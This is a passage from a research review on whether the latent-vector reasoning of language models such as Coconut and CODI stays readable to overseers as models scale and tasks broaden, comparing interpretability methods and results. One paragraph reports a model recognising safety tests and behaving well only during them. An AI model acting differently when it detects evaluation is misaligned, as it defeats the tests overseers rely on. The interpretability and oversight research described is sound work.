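The researchers who raised this worry presented it as a possibility. Cywinski and colleagues find it plausible that more advanced latent reasoning models "may be substantially harder to interpret using current techniques". Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that tools such as the logit lens "may be ineffective" on models with a weaker language prior, such as those that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Their warning concerns how a model learned to reason, so it could apply equally to small and large models.

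Neither team sets out a full argument, but their remarks and related work suggest something like this:

1. A latent vector can hold far more information than a written token.
2. Larger models will use that room, for instance by keeping several candidate solutions in one vector.
3. Latent vectors will drift away from the representations of ordinary words.
4. Broader tasks will involve steps that no single word names and that don't fall neatly one to a vector.
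5. On those tasks, researchers will usually have no answer key to check a reading against.
6. Tools will not improve fast enough to make up for all this.

If all six premises hold, latent reasoning becomes harder to read. This could happen even if some of them are false. For example, the logit lens would fail on vectors that had drifted away from words, even if each vector held a single number.

Size mainly affects whether models use the extra room, while breadth produces reasoning steps that have no names and tasks that have no answer keys. Drift depends on the training method. Breadth may contribute to it indirectly, because developers have fewer worked solutions outside subjects like maths and may turn to methods that don't need any. The first five premises don't settle whether tools will keep up, which depends on future research.

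### How much can one vector hold?

Llama 3.2 1B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so one written token carries at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. A vector in the same model has 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, its nominal capacity is

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

or about 1,931 tokens' worth. This example comes from Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. Others make the same comparison with different models. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) arrives at a 2,700-fold "bandwidth gap", and the online essay *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* puts the information lost in text first among the reasons why developers might switch.

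The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the model can tell every possible setting of those 32,768 bits apart. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a more careful formula for the capacity of m vectors:

C = m × d_eff × log₂ B

Here d_eff is the number of effective coordinates in each vector, and B is the number of values that remain distinguishable in each coordinate. If only 100 coordinates matter and the model distinguishes four values (2 bits) in each, one vector carries 100 × 2 = 200 bits, however many bits the computer uses to store it. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) similarly counts only the reliable bits per dimension.

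Kuratov and colleagues measured how much information a real model can extract from a single vector. They froze the model, placed one trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model could reproduce the text. Llama 3.2 1B reproduced book passages of up to 512 tokens with 99 per cent accuracy. Since the model can predict much of a book without the vector, the team also calculated how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. The reduction was about 2,120 bits, or 6.5 per cent of the vector's nominal capacity.

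Larger Llama models extracted more information, about 3,290 bits at 3 billion parameters and 4,870 at 8 billion. This gives some support to the idea that larger models have more usable capacity. The share of theoretical capacity in use was also higher in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but it fell as models in the Pythia family grew.

These figures are still weak evidence about reasoning, because an outside optimiser made the vectors and the model only had to recite from them. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the last one per cent of errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. When the model had to generate the text itself, it went wrong at once and rarely recovered. They solved this by adding target tokens one at a time, and could then store an average of about 1,440 tokens perfectly in one vector of Llama 3.1 8B. But putting such a vector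 in front of a prompt made models worse at multiple-choice questions, even when the original text was still in the context, and almost destroyed their ability to generate answers. They conclude that a vector can make a model recite a text without encoding anything the model can use flexibly.

In the team problem, by comparison, the numbers run from 1 to 10, so the first subtotal has 19 possible values and the multiplier has 10. The two subtotals together therefore form one of 190 combinations, which takes less than 8 bits to store. CODI's six latent vectors have a nominal capacity of 196,608 bits. A model with that much spare capacity could be doing much more than anyone has read, but the spare capacity is no reason to think that it is.

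### Does one vector hold several candidate solutions?

The best-known proposal for how models might use the space in a latent vector is parallel search, which Hao and colleagues thought they saw in Coconut. A logic puzzle might state that Rex is a dax, that all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and that all wugs are blickets, and then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A written chain has to name either "wug" or "zug" next, but a latent vector could blend both, letting the model follow the two branches at once. Researchers call this superposition.

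*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) shows in theory how a two-layer model could search a graph this way. It also finds that latent vectors in a small trained model resemble nodes within reach more than distant ones, and those at the edge of the search most. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses how training could produce this behaviour in a simplified two-layer model. In this analysis, the model gives several branches similar weight when it is uncertain, because there is a limit on how strongly it favours any one branch.

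For models that began with ordinary text training, the evidence is mostly against superposition, in which a model carries several candidate reasoning traces at once. Some later work still treats superposition as established. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, credits Coconut with demonstrating it, and *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* assumes that CODI and Coconut both carry several candidate traces at every step.

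The most direct test comes from Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, who looked for superposition in three settings. The simplest uses Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training. At each step the model gives every vocabulary word k a probability pₖ, and the next input is a weighted mixture of the words' embeddings:

ẽ = Σ pₖ eₖ

They ran this on QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and at intervals replaced the mixture with its single most likely word. If the model were carrying several possible words forward at once, this should have changed its hidden states. The hidden states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Part of the reason is that the mixture was usually close to a single word already. Its weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, compared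 with 0.69 for an even split between two words.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several random words. The logit lens readout still narrowed sharply in the final layers. It stayed spread out when they used random weights instead of trained ones, and the narrowing grew steadily during pretraining. They infer that learning to predict the next token makes a model's predictions converge on a single token.

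They then used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three other pretrained models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, on the logic puzzles. Removing the latent vectors lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. In GPT-2, the final answer dominated the readout from the first step, ranking above the intermediate step that should have come next. The model seems to have worked out the answer while processing the question and then copied it through the latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe interpret the original Coconut evidence the same way. Hao and colleagues had shown that one candidate took most of the probability but hadn't identified it, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that it was the model's final answer. Aswal and colleagues add that real superposition requires the model to keep representing wrong candidates too. The probability they measured was concentrated on nodes that led to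 the target.

Only small models trained from scratch behaved as the theory predicts. At intermediate steps, these models split the probability between the correct next node and its wrong neighbours. Without latent vectors, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5 to 13.8 per cent.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text pretraining, so it doesn't show that pretraining prevents superposition. The models trained from scratch also worked on simplified puzzles with a vocabulary of 40 tokens, and they were trained to output the first node after one latent vector, the second after two, and so on. Those that had first learned to write out solutions still represented several candidates at once, so some next-token training is compatible with superposition.

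In these small models, the width of the vectors mattered far more than the number of layers. Of two models with about 15 million parameters each, the one with two layers and 768-number vectors reached 96.0 per cent, while the one with twelve layers and 320-number vectors reached 72.4 per cent and barely relied on its latent vectors. So if larger models do more parallel search, wider vectors may be the reason. Width alone isn't enough, though, since QwQ-32B has vectors of 5,120 numbers and showed no sign of parallel search.

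Larson (2026), in *The Gradient Does Not See Rank*, tried to count the paths more directly. He passed each of CODI's latent vectors through a 16-by-16 matrix, whose rank is the number of independent components it contains, and then cut the matrix down to a single component. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by no more than 0.6 points. But the same operation had just as little effect on an ordinary GPT-2 with no latent vectors, so the result doesn't show whether the other fifteen components were unused or the model ignored those positions altogether. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) gives better evidence of unused capacity. It found that latent vectors from ordinary training were so similar that most maths questions shared a nearly identical vector with another question.

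Coconut and CODI leave most of their latent vectors' capacity unused, but developers can train models to use more of it. *MUX* (2026) describes latent vectors built to encode several written tokens at once, and shows that they can represent a whole step of a parallel search. It also reports the best results of any latent method across 32 maths settings.

A vector can still be readable when it holds several candidates in superposition. Applied to an even blend of "wug" and "zug", the logit lens should list both. Reading the vector would become harder if it blended hundreds of candidates, or if the candidates were whole strategies rather than words. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that useful parallel reasoning would have to combine whole strategies, since many of the mixtures they saw in Soft Thinking only combined alternatives such as two types of bracket.

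### Will latent vectors drift away from words?

CODI learns to reason in vectors and in text at the same time, and Cywinski and colleagues suspect that this leads it to reason similarly in both. A model trained purely by reinforcement learning (rewarded for right answers, with no written solutions to imitate) might instead develop "more alien representations". *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes the related point that aligning CODI with its teacher encourages the latent vectors to inherit the step-by-step structure of the written solution.

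The reasoning behind this premise is sound as far as it goes. A model can represent 16 in many ways, only a few of which match the output matrix, and a reward for correct answers doesn't favour those few. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds this point into a cautious definition that counts tokens as readable only if their meanings come from pretraining. This excludes Coconut's vectors, regardless of what a tool can find in them.

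Current models show a few weak hints of drift. *A*-Thought-V2* (2026) plots the hidden states of a nine-billion-parameter model on a competition maths problem, and the latent states form a compact cluster, separate from most of the text states. But that model's training ties its latent vectors to mixtures of vocabulary words, so the separation could be little more than a constant offset marking latent mode, which a learned translation would remove.

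Another hint comes from a footnote in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's paper. In three of their four arithmetic models, the logit lens puts at least 90 per cent of its probability on ten words for the typical problem. In the fourth, CODI built on Llama 3.2 1B, reaching that share takes about 5,000 words. This fits the idea that vectors move away from the vocabulary as models grow. But the probability stays concentrated in Coconut built on the same Llama model, so size can't be the whole explanation.

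Latent vectors may also become harder to read if they drift towards concepts shared across languages. *Is continuous CoT better suited for multi-lingual reasoning?* (2026) finds that CODI generalises well to new languages and infers that its latent vectors are less tied to any one language, but does not examine the vectors themselves. If the inference is right, a vector might represent a concept that English, Urdu and other languages all express, and its logit lens readout could look muddled even if the concept is familiar.

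The premise gives the least support to the claim about size, because it does not imply that a bigger model trained by the same method on the same data will drift further.

### What if a step has no name, or no vector of its own?

School arithmetic suits the logit lens unusually well because the intermediate results are numbers, and numbers such as 8 and 16 are single tokens in Llama's vocabulary. Even so, one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's methods could be used on only 460 of the 1,319 test problems, because it requires every number in a problem to be a single token and to appear only once, along with a few other conditions.

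In most other tasks, an intermediate step is more like "this clause probably conflicts with the one on page two", which no single token can express. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues think the real advantage of latent reasoning may be that it can express intermediate computations that no word matches. If they are right, the steps that make latent reasoning worthwhile would also be the hardest to read with the logit lens. A trained probe could still detect such a step, but only if someone thought to look for it and could label examples.

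Reasoning steps may also stop corresponding to individual latent vectors. In the multilingual study, CODI's six latent vectors replaced written solutions averaging about 176 tokens for maths questions and 299 for commonsense questions. If the reasoning were spread evenly, each vector would stand for about 50 written tokens in the commonsense questions, but CODI's training does not require an even spread. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) avoids this problem by assigning each latent step a fixed number of consecutive written tokens during training, so it is reasonable to expect the same spread afterwards.

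A more capable model might also skip steps. In the team problem, each of the 8 members becomes part of a group of three, so the answer is also 8 × 3. A model that used this method would never compute 16, and a researcher searching for 16 would wrongly conclude that part of its reasoning was hidden. Models do seem to use different methods. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the latent vectors of a Coconut model for the numbers in the standard solution, they found a complete set in 54 per cent of correctly answered problems. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65 per cent.

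### Checking a reading without an answer key

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that, unlike that search, doesn't require knowing the solutions beforehand. It takes the top number in each latent vector and looks for a sum that could have produced it from numbers in the question or from earlier vectors. It then tests the guess by changing one of the numbers in the question. If the vector holds 3 + 5 = 8, changing the 5 to a 6 should turn the 8 into a 9. For Coconut built on GPT-2 small, the method recovered a full solution for 93 per cent of correct answers when at least one of three such tests had to succeed at each step, and for 67 per cent when all three had to.

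This is an advance because the researcher no longer needs to know the solution. But the method still depends on the rules of arithmetic, which determine exactly how a subtotal must change when an input does. If a model is evaluating whether a tenant should sign a lease and someone changes the notice period, no rule specifies what the model's third intermediate thought should become. Researchers could check whether the readout changed in a sensible direction, but a wrong readout might pass that test too.

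The hardest premise to dispute is that researchers lack an answer key. This would hold even if a model's latent vectors were perfectly organized, because it concerns what researchers know about the task.

### Where current tools already struggle

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that most existing techniques struggle with today's important behaviours, which involve large models, complex environments, agents acting over many turns, and long chains of thought. Sparse autoencoders still leave a significant reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away". When patching changes one part of a model, other parts can compensate, an effect the paper calls self-repair, which makes the results hard to interpret.

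According to a companion post from Google DeepMind, part of the difficulty is that most of these methods implicitly focus on a single pass through a model's layers, while a reasoning model makes thousands of passes, each building on text from the ones before. The team considers this an open but tractable research problem.

These complaints support the general worry about size and breadth, but they concern models that reason in text. One of the obstacles is smaller in latent reasoning. A model that writes its reasoning samples each token from a probability distribution, which blocks the gradients that researchers use to trace influence backwards. Coconut and CODI pass their vectors along without sampling, so Aswal and colleagues could calculate directly how the loss responds to each latent vector.

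### Why larger models might be no harder to read, or easier

The opposing argument is that pretraining may keep latent reasoning readable. A model trained on trillions of words already has representations of numbers, people, promises and contracts, and training it to reason in vectors may simply reuse them. Building a private code from nothing would take more training and might bring no reward. On this view, more text should strengthen the language prior. The Pythia result fits, since the model's tendency to settle on a single word grew throughout pretraining. But the support is modest because this narrowing appeared in the last layers, where a model that predicts words has to settle on one anyway.

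More capable models may also form cleaner concepts. A weak model often relies on a mix of partly reliable shortcuts, which are hard to describe because they follow no simple rule. A stronger one may add reliably and use a subtotal the same way every time. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results are consistent with this. Their method for recovering solutions without an answer key succeeded much less often when the model's answer was wrong, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points in Coconut built on GPT-2 small. If the same pattern held between models, one that made fewer mistakes would be readable more often. It might not hold, because a stronger model can also reach the right answer while skipping steps, as in 8 × 3.

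Simple tools have also worked on some large models. Google DeepMind's team notes that sparse autoencoders kept working when researchers scaled them up to leading models. The team also describes how Anthropic dealt with Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise safety tests and behave well in them. Researchers derived one direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's hidden states, and the measured rate of misbehaviour rose from zero to about 8 per cent. A partial understanding of the model was enough for this purpose. However, finding one such direction is much easier than recovering a whole line of reasoning.

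Finally, the spare capacity may go unused, as it seems to in most of the models above. But that depends on which models developers choose to build. Google DeepMind's team expects the field to move to latent reasoning eventually because vectors can carry much more information than tokens. If that is the reason for the move, the models that replace written reasoning will be trained in ways that make them use the extra capacity, and today's Coconut and CODI will be a poor guide to them. If developers move mainly to save time, six vectors holding a few ordinary concepts each would already be useful, so the spare capacity could stay unused. The team calls it "highly unclear" which of today's latent reasoning models resemble future ones.

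## Does readability fall when the same method is applied to a larger model?

The most direct evidence on size comes from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who trained Coconut and CODI on two base models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 1B (roughly ten times as many). They then tried to read all four models with the same two methods. The two CODI models were about equally readable, but the larger Coconut model was much harder to read than the smaller one. The Coconut result is the strongest support for the claim that size makes latent reasoning harder to read, although the larger model also hardly uses its latent vectors, which may explain most of the drop in readability.

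### Searching for a known solution

One of their test problems shows how both methods work. Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has won 5 fewer. Together they hold a tenth of all the medals ever awarded for counting, and the question is how many have been awarded in total. The standard solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390.

Backtracking search checks whether a solution that the researchers already know appears in the latent vectors. For each vector, the search keeps the ten words that the logit lens ranks highest. It then works backwards:

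1. It checks that 390 is in the list at the answer position, which is trivially true if the model answered correctly.
2. It looks for 39 and 10, the numbers that produce 390, at earlier positions.
3. Before the position where it found 39, it looks for 22 and 17, and before 17 it looks for 22 and 5.
4. It counts the solution as found only if every number turns up in an order that the arithmetic allows.

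In the strict version of the search, all of these numbers have to appear in latent vectors. The lenient version takes 22, 5 and 10 from the question, so only 17 and 39 have to appear. This seems fairer, because the model can attend to the question and doesn't need to copy 22 into a vector. In CODI built on Llama, 17 is the top number in the third vector and 39 in the fifth, the same positions where Cywinski and colleagues found their subtotals.

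Ten words per position might include the right numbers by luck. To estimate how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched each problem's vectors for five solutions to other problems of the same length. Even the best of the five appeared in 2 to 8 per cent of problems. The lenient search found a real solution in 65 to 93 per cent of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. It also found one in 24 to 36 per cent of wrongly answered problems, but in those the vectors represented a wrong solution more strongly.

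When the search failed on a correct answer, the cause was often mundane. In one problem, the model added three numbers at once where the standard solution added two and then the third. In another, it represented 30 per cent as 30, while the solution had 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that their figures are a lower bound on readability. But these examples all come from Coconut on GPT-2 small, so they don't explain why the search fails on larger models.

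### Reconstructing a solution without knowing it

Forward chaining, the method that needs no answer key, starts from the top number in each latent vector and tries to explain it. On the medals problem it goes like this:

1. The first vector contains no number. The second contains 39, but the method finds no calculation that could have produced it from the numbers available at that point, so it moves on.
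2. The third vector contains 17. The method finds two possible explanations, 5 + 22 − 10 and 22 − 5.
3. It tests 5 + 22 − 10 by editing the question and running the model again. Changing 22 to 23 should turn the 17 into 18, and it does. Changing 5 to 6 should also give 18, but the vector shows 16. Changing 10 to 20 should give 7, but the vector still shows 17.
4. It tests 22 − 5 in the same way, and all three edits give the predicted number.
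5. It explains the 39 in the fifth vector as 22 + 17, which passes three tests, and the final 390 as 39 × 10, which passes two. It then joins the steps into a solution.

The results depend heavily on how many tests a step must pass. Requiring one success out of three would accept the incorrect step 5 + 22 − 10, so the highest success rates may include some false steps. Requiring all three would reject the whole medals solution because of its last step. It would also penalise the model's arithmetic errors, such as answering 400 instead of 380 when the question gives Izzy 6 fewer medals.

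The unexplained 39 in the second vector suggests that even a verified solution can leave out part of the computation. When 22 is changed to 23, the 39 changes to 41, the correct new total, even though the 18 needed to calculate it isn't the top number until the next vector. The model may be calculating the total in a second way that the method doesn't detect.

### The effect of moving from GPT-2 to Llama

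The table gives results for all four models in per cent, except for the last column, which is in percentage points. The two middle columns cover only correctly answered problems. The results for three of the models fall within the ranges shown.

| Model | Accuracy on GSM8k | Solution found, lenient search | Solution found, strict search | Accuracy lost with averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
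| Coconut, GPT-2 small | 33.1 | 93 | 65 | 26.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 35.7 | 65–71 | 8–17 | 5.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 small | 42.2 | 65–71 | 8–17 | 31.5 |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 56.0 | 65–71 | 8–17 | 25.0 |

Size made little difference to CODI's readability. Results from the lenient search changed by at most 6 points, and the share of correct answers with a verified solution from forward chaining changed by at most 8, even though the larger CODI spreads its probability over thousands of words, compared with about ten for the smaller one. The correct subtotal still tended to be the most probable number, but this helps only when researchers know they are looking for a number.

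The larger CODI may be slightly more readable than these figures suggest. Long solutions are harder to recover. For CODI on GPT-2 small, the lenient search succeeded on 85 per cent of two-step problems but only 20 per cent of five-step ones. The larger model answers more problems correctly, so its correct answers probably include more long problems, which would lower its average recovery rate.

For Coconut, scores fell by 22 to 28 points on the lenient search, by about 50 on the strict search, and by up to 49 on forward chaining. Dilgren and Wiegreffe say the larger Coconut doesn't "show its work" nearly as much as the smaller one. Measured by backtracking search, though, the larger Coconut is about as readable as both CODI models, and the smaller Coconut is more readable than the other three.

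A difference in training could explain part of the fall in readability. Coconut's training replaced each written step with two latent vectors on GPT-2 small, but with only one on Llama. GPT-2 small seems to use the extra vector for the inputs to a calculation. In one problem, one of its vectors shows 3 and 10 and the next shows 30, and later one shows 5 and 8 and the next shows 40. With one vector per step, Llama has less room to represent the inputs separately. This might account for much of the fall in the strict search, but probably not for the fall in forward chaining, which needs only the results.

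### Is the larger Coconut unreadable, or just not using its vectors?

The last column of the table suggests another explanation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced each latent vector with the average vector for that position over many problems, which removes everything specific to the problem but keeps the number of vectors the same. The small Coconut lost more than three-quarters of its accuracy, while the larger one lost about a sixth. The larger one also settled on its final answer after less than a quarter of its latent steps on average, compared with more than two-thirds for the small one.

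The larger Coconut must therefore do most of its reasoning outside the latent vectors, either while it processes the question or when it produces the answer. If the vectors contain little reasoning, failing to find any there doesn't show that the model encodes it in a format people can't read. The result is still bad for an overseer, because reading the vectors explains less about how the larger model reached its answer. But a better translation of the vectors would not help much, and the overseer would need to examine how the model processes the question and produces the answer.

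A larger model may need its latent vectors less whenever it is given the same easy task as a smaller one, because it can work out more in one pass through its layers. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer with no intermediate reasoning, Llama 3.2 1B got 30.1 per cent of the problems right and GPT-2 small got 16.8 per cent. They also trained versions that can either answer directly or use latent vectors first. With CODI, using the vectors raised accuracy by 5.9 points on GPT-2 small and lowered it by 2.4 points on Llama. Cywinski and colleagues had found a gain of 4.9 points on Llama with a similar set-up, so even the direction of the effect seems to depend on the training run. To isolate the effect of size on readability, researchers would need to give the larger model harder problems, so that both models depended on their latent vectors to a similar degree.

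The larger Coconut model may also be a weak example of the method. It scored 35.7 per cent, while Shen and colleagues reported 45.3 per cent for Coconut on the same base model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that Shen and colleagues used different training settings, and they point out that Hao and colleagues got only 31.7 per cent with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. This is a reasonable defence of their work as a replication, but the higher-scoring model might rely more on its latent vectors, and we don't know how readable those would be.

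Finally, GPT-2 and Llama differ in much more than size. Llama 3.2 is five years newer, its developers trained it on far more text and then taught it to follow instructions, and its vocabulary is more than twice as large. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained the two models differently. Coconut went through its training data 50 times on GPT-2 small and 10 times on Llama. For CODI, the weight on the loss term that ties latent reasoning to written reasoning was 1 on GPT-2 small and 20 on Llama. The higher weight might have kept the larger CODI model readable. With only two models per method, the effect of size can't be separated from the effects of these other differences.

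### A second comparison at the same two sizes

Aswal and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.2 1B. On arithmetic, they found the larger models' latent vectors harder to decode overall. Coconut's first vectors decoded to formatting marks, and its later ones repeatedly decoded to the same few numbers. CODI's decoded to a mixture of numbers, words and operators, without the neat alternation of the GPT-2 version. In the Coconut model trained with disturbed lessons, the logit lens found correct intermediate results less often than in a model with no training on the task. Yet the Coconut model solved 51.7 per cent of the problems, more than any of the team's other latent reasoning models.

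Their patching experiments support the view that the larger Coconut makes little use of its vectors. On GPT-2 small, restoring all the latent vectors from the original problem undid most of the effect of switching to a different question, but on Llama it had almost no effect. Llama's vectors also hardly change between steps. About 85 per cent of their variation consists of differences between problems that stay fixed across steps, compared with 26 per cent on GPT-2 small. A model that worked through a problem step by step in these vectors would presumably change them more.

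One result from Aswal and colleagues seems to contradict this. Deleting the larger Coconut's latent vectors cut its accuracy from 33.2 to 12.1 per cent. But much of that drop could come from disrupting the model rather than removing information, because deleting the pause tokens from the pause-token model on Llama also cut accuracy, from 26.8 to 3.9 per cent, even though patching those tokens had almost no effect. Averaging the vectors instead of deleting them, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did, avoids this problem.

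CODI is the more worrying case because the larger model clearly uses its latent vectors. Patching them has a strong effect, and deleting them lowers accuracy from 44.6 to 23.5 per cent. If these vectors are also harder to decode, readability has fallen in the sense that matters to an overseer. The number of directions that account for most of the vectors' influence on the answer also rose, from an average of 36 out of 768 to 168 out of 2,048, so a researcher would have almost five times as many to label. In Coconut, the number rose from 127 to about 303, which is a slightly smaller share of the total. On the logic puzzles, it fell to two in both models, so the number doesn't always rise with model size.

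The hard-to-read CODI vectors are difficult to reconcile with the results of the other two teams that built CODI on Llama 3.2 1B. Cywinski and colleagues found the subtotals in fixed positions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered full solutions for about two-thirds of correct answers. The scoring may explain some of the difference. Dilgren and Wiegreffe take the highest-ranked number and ignore any brackets or stray words above it, so they can succeed even when the list looks unreadable. The three models were also trained differently, and their accuracy in latent mode ranged from 41.6 to 56.0 per cent. Differences between training runs at one size could easily be as large as any effect of size in these studies.

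Aswal and colleagues do report one pattern in GPT-2 small that clearly failed to carry over to the larger Llama model. In GPT-2 small, the influential directions stayed much the same from step to step when the vectors had little effect on the answer, and changed more when the vectors had a large effect. Had this pattern held, researchers might have used it to estimate how much a model relies on its latent reasoning. So even if larger models are no less readable in principle, researchers may have to work out how to read each one separately, which would take more effort.

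### Edits that work at eight billion parameters

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI on larger models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) and concluded that latent vectors are "faithful, compressed encodings" of reasoning. The paper does not show whether latent reasoning remains readable at eight billion parameters, because it gives only one set of results for its interpretability tests and does not name the model they come from. It breaks down results by size only for the accuracy gains from editing the vectors.

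The interpretability tests compare latent vectors with the hidden states of a model that writes out its steps. A linear map applied to the latent vectors predicted those hidden states much better than the unchanged vectors did. When the team fed the latent vectors to the output layer, the top word matched the corresponding written step 38 per cent of the time. Neither result shows that the model uses what the vectors contain. The latent vectors and written steps could be similar only because they derive from the same question, and the team did not run the tests on a model without latent reasoning for comparison.

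The team's interventions suggest that the latent vectors have little effect on most answers. Deleting all of them changed 10.7 per cent of answers. Transplanting a whole sequence of them from one problem into another changed 2.5 per cent, whereas transplanting a written chain of thought changed 95 per cent. The vectors can still influence the model, since a small push in the direction that favours the correct answer changed 24 per cent of answers. But because about nine in ten answers stay the same without the vectors, even a perfect reading of them would explain little about most answers.

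The edits raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points across the three models and four test sets. One kind of edit uses the linear map to move latent vectors towards the states associated with written steps. On GSM8k, it improved Coconut by 1.1 points on the 3B Llama and 1.4 on the 8B Llama, and CODI by 0.7 and 1.5 points. These gains are weak evidence that latent vectors keep a simple relationship to written reasoning at eight billion parameters. A gain of 1.5 points is only about 20 of the 1,319 test problems, and an edit can help without anyone understanding what the vector represents.

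### What happened as ordinary models grew

Researchers have studied ordinary language models over a much wider range of sizes, and early results were discouraging. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a smaller model, then scored how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Just over 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. OpenAI, where the team worked, noted that the technique "works poorly for larger models", possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. But scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions, and such models have improved greatly since then. Holding the tool fixed at its 2023 level therefore exaggerates how much readability falls with size.

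Results were more mixed for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how the model picks the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80 per cent of the direct effect on the correct letter's score. Copying the states of these 45 components from one question into another carried over most of the model's performance. The standard tools, including activation patching, worked on Chinchilla much as they had on models hundreds of times smaller.

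Working out what those components represent was harder. Some heads seemed to pick out "the Nth item in a list", and the team could compress the relevant signals to three dimensions without hurting performance. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. Their description was partly right, and it failed in ways they could not fully explain. Larger models also gain abilities that smaller ones lack, so researchers cannot always compare sizes. The team could not do so here because the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task. The seven-billion-parameter model chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about as often as chance.

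Later studies of circuits, the sets of connected components behind a particular behaviour, disagree on the effect of size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) maps circuits in five models from the Pythia family and reports that they contain 29 to 32 per cent of all connections in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, but only about 3 per cent in the largest, with 1.4 billion. Because the largest model has far more connections overall, its circuits still contain about five times as many as the smallest model's, by a rough count based on the number of heads and MLPs. They also reproduce the full model's output probabilities less closely, with the divergence roughly doubling from about 0.25 to between 0.51 and 0.65.

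*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines three types of circuit in six models and finds that the difficulty of interpreting them is "not a monotone function of model size". The design of the attention layers mattered more. In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values to save memory, each circuit was concentrated in one or two heads and stayed stable when the input changed. Models of similar size with standard attention had more diffuse circuits. GPT-2 has standard attention, while Llama 3.2 has grouped-query attention. If the finding extends to latent reasoning, Llama's design should make it easier to study, and the comparison between the two models may understate the effect of size.

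Results with sparse autoencoders are just as mixed. In *SAIF* (2025), a study of how models follow instructions, the larger models were easier to interpret with a small dictionary. A dictionary of about 16,000 directions gave almost no interpretable features for Gemma 2 2B, though one of about 65,000 worked, while the smallest available dictionaries worked well for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a system for explaining such features on three layers of Gemma 2 27B. Explanation quality dipped in the middle layer, as it did in the 9B model, but varied much more across layers.

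A common argument is that larger models will be harder to interpret because they pack more features into the same dimensions, which would make each feature harder to isolate. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey, presents this as a hypothesis. It states more firmly that the number of possible interactions between layers makes manual analysis infeasible in very large models, and it leaves open whether automated methods are reliable at that scale. A model's design can also affect how interpretability changes with scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds that models with a built-in module for human-readable concepts scored better on four measures of interpretability as training compute increased, in a series of models with up to eight billion parameters. Those measures apply to a design that makes concepts explicit, so we can infer little from them about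 Coconut or CODI.

Some recent tools grow along with the model they explain. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which start as two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe a hidden state in words, and the other learns to rebuild it from the description. Researchers found the descriptions readable and informative on three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which is far larger than any continuous-thought model discussed above. The descriptions also contained false statements about the text the model had been reading, and further training did not make these less frequent. Researchers can catch such errors in an ordinary model by checking the text, but they would have no written step to check against if a description of a latent vector gave the wrong intermediate step.

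## Does readability fall when the tasks go beyond arithmetic?

Nobody knows yet, because researchers have found very few models that depend on their latent vectors for anything except arithmetic. If a model reaches the same answers without its vectors, reading them explains little about those answers, and failing to read them doesn't show that they contain hidden reasoning. The clearest results beyond school maths come from artificial tasks, where the tools find fewer intermediate steps as problems get longer and harder.

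### Logic puzzles that need no latent vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, that require following chains of made-up categories. ProsQA solutions take three to six steps. PrOntoQA solutions take six steps and end in "true" or "false".

To find out how many latent vectors the models needed, the researchers stopped the latent reasoning after zero to five of the usual six vectors and forced an answer. They recorded the smallest number of vectors after which the answer stayed the same as the one the model gave with all six. For models that write out their reasoning, they removed whole written steps instead. The table gives the average percentage of the reasoning that each model needed.

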